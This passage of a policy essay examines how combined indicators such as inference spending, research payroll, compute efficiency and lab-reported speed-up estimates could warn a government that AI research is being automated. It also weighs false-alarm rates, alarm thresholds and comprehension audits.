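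Automation on its own would probably add far less than a doubling. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 researchers, heavy use of AI agents raised total spending by 11%. If every company doing AI research went through the same change, then

effect on all business research = 11% × 5.4% = 0.6%

At the 2023 share, the effect would be 1%, which nobody could detect in a total whose growth rate fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

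The separate line for AI research would show the change more clearly, as a rise of 11%. But that line grew by at least 66% in 2023, before AI did much of the research. A government would need to know, to within a few percent, what AI research spending would have been without automation, and the published AI figures rely too heavily on estimates for that.

### What a combination can show

Chan and colleagues argue that measures of automation work best together, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. Suppose a lab's internal inference is rising, its research payroll is flat, and its models are improving faster. Inference might rise because more staff are using the same tools, but then payroll should rise too. Models might improve faster because of larger training runs. To test for that, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute efficiency, meaning how much less compute a lab needs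 each year to reach a given test score.

Some invented probabilities show how much the combination adds. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that AI is taking over a lab's research and a 90% chance that the company is simply growing.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if AI is taking over | Chance if the company is simply growing | Chance of automation after seeing this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
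| Internal inference rises sharply | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| Research payroll stays flat | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| Models improve faster for a given amount of compute | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The three signs are 2, 2.5 and 3 times as likely if AI research is being automated as if it is not. If the signs are independent, all three together are 2 × 2.5 × 3 = 15 times as likely. Seeing all three would therefore raise the odds of automation from 1:9 to 15:9, which is a rise in probability from 10% to 63%. The strongest sign alone would raise the probability to 25%.

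The true probability could be higher. Inference and payroll normally rise together in a growing company, so one may rise without the other less often than the table implies. If this happened half as often, the three signs would be 30 times as likely under automation as without it, and the probability would be 77%.

The output measure matters because automation doesn't guarantee faster progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, that labs may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. The combination can also miss real automation, because payroll will rise if the lab responds by hiring.

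Existing official statistics give very little warning that AI research is being automated. Sarma and colleagues expect that inferring automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than monitoring inside the labs.

### When three series share one cause

Suppose Taiwan's exports, US computer imports and electricity sales in Virginia all jump in the same month. If each has a 5% chance of jumping that far by accident, and the three are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But a wave of data-centre building to serve customers would move all three, and some of the servers counted in Taiwan's exports are counted again in US imports a few weeks later. If the three series always moved together, the chance would be one in 20, the same as for one series.

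For n equally noisy series, with a correlation of ρ between each pair,

equivalent number of independent series = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three series with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 carry as much information as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, independent series. The second and third together therefore add only about 15% to the information in the first.

Measures of AI's capabilities have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, so the acceleration doesn't confirm that AI research is being automated.

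Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures are not fully independent of each other. Both labs use classifications from Epoch AI and rely on AI models to judge the work, so both could be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between one lab's usage records and its payroll would be more convincing than agreement between the two labs' figures.

### The record of a real warning indicator

The yield curve, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government bonds, has a long record as an economic warning indicator. Long-term rates are usually higher. When short-term rates rise above them, the curve "inverts", and a recession often follows. In 2018 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that an inversion had preceded every US recession since 1955 by 6 to 24 months, with only one false alarm, in the mid-1960s. The curve inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted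 for about two years, but no recession began in that time.

That record is based on nine recessions before 2018, and the indicator was still misleading afterwards. Research automation has taken off at most once, so nobody can yet say how often an indicator of it would fail.

A short record is also weak evidence about false alarms. If a new monthly indicator runs for two years without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12% a month, because an indicator with that rate has a 5% chance of going 24 months without one. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the following year would be 78%.

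Watching more series makes false alarms more common. Six monthly series, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, would produce an average of 6 × 12 × 0.05 = 3.6 a year. If a government acted only when the same series gave an alarm two months running, and errors were independent from month to month, the average would fall to about 0.2 a year. The government would also act a month later, and in the illustration Claude's share would rise from 26% to 39% during that month.

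### Where to set the alarm

The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets off. Let F be the cost of acting when nothing is happening, M the cost of failing to act when something is, and p the probability that it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

A government should act at a probability of 5% if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and at 50% if the two do equal harm. In the invented example above, any one of the three signs would justify a small inquiry, but only all three together would justify something as disruptive as restricting a lab's training runs.

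The costs themselves are in dispute. Sarma and colleagues say that preparing too little can leave dangerous capabilities without safeguards, while preparing too much can produce rules that favour large companies over start-ups and prevent research, a loss nobody can count. They also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the formula, a large enough M pushes the threshold to nearly zero.

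An inquiry need not be expensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. But it lasted 11 weeks, long enough for Claude's share to rise from 26% to about 61% on the illustrative line. A government that wanted the results before AI led half the research would have to start while the evidence was still weak.

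Investigating a warning would also require an agency that can demand records itself, because the Census Bureau cannot share a lab's answers with a regulator. Without such an agency, even a perfect indicator would lead only to a public announcement.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling in the speed of progress, shows how hard it is to apply a precise line. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

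Bot Mutiny reports that METR's own estimate in November was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. That would have triggered a rule to act once there is a 10% chance of being above 2, but not a rule to act once the best estimate reaches 2.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They are wary of "trip wires" that trigger a policy automatically, because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones without much change in policy. Requiring officials to reassess within a month of a threshold being crossed seems more realistic than committing them to a particular response.

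### The objection from comprehension audits

Even a well-measured series doesn't show how much automation is too much. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, raise this objection to the measures Chan and colleagues propose. They add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its published figures would lead it to limit anything. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define useful red lines. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real risk.

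Bodkin and colleagues want to test people's understanding instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to pause its development until they could. Bodkin and colleagues found some evidence that people are paying less attention to each piece of code. In open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per line of AI-assisted code had fallen by mid-2026 to 36% of the overall rate in early 2024. For code with no detected AI use, the rate had fallen to 46%.

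The objection is right about any single number presented as the point of danger. It is weaker against a threshold for starting an inquiry, because officials can set that by weighing the effort of an inquiry against the harm of missing something. The audits need a threshold too, since auditors have to decide how many gaps in understanding amount to a failure. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature and that no lab has tried them.

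The proposed pilot would take about three months and include at least 22 audits. If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²²). But an audit measures whether a lab's staff understand their work, and they could understand all of it while the lab improved its models three times as fast as before. A government worried about acceleration would still need figures on speed.
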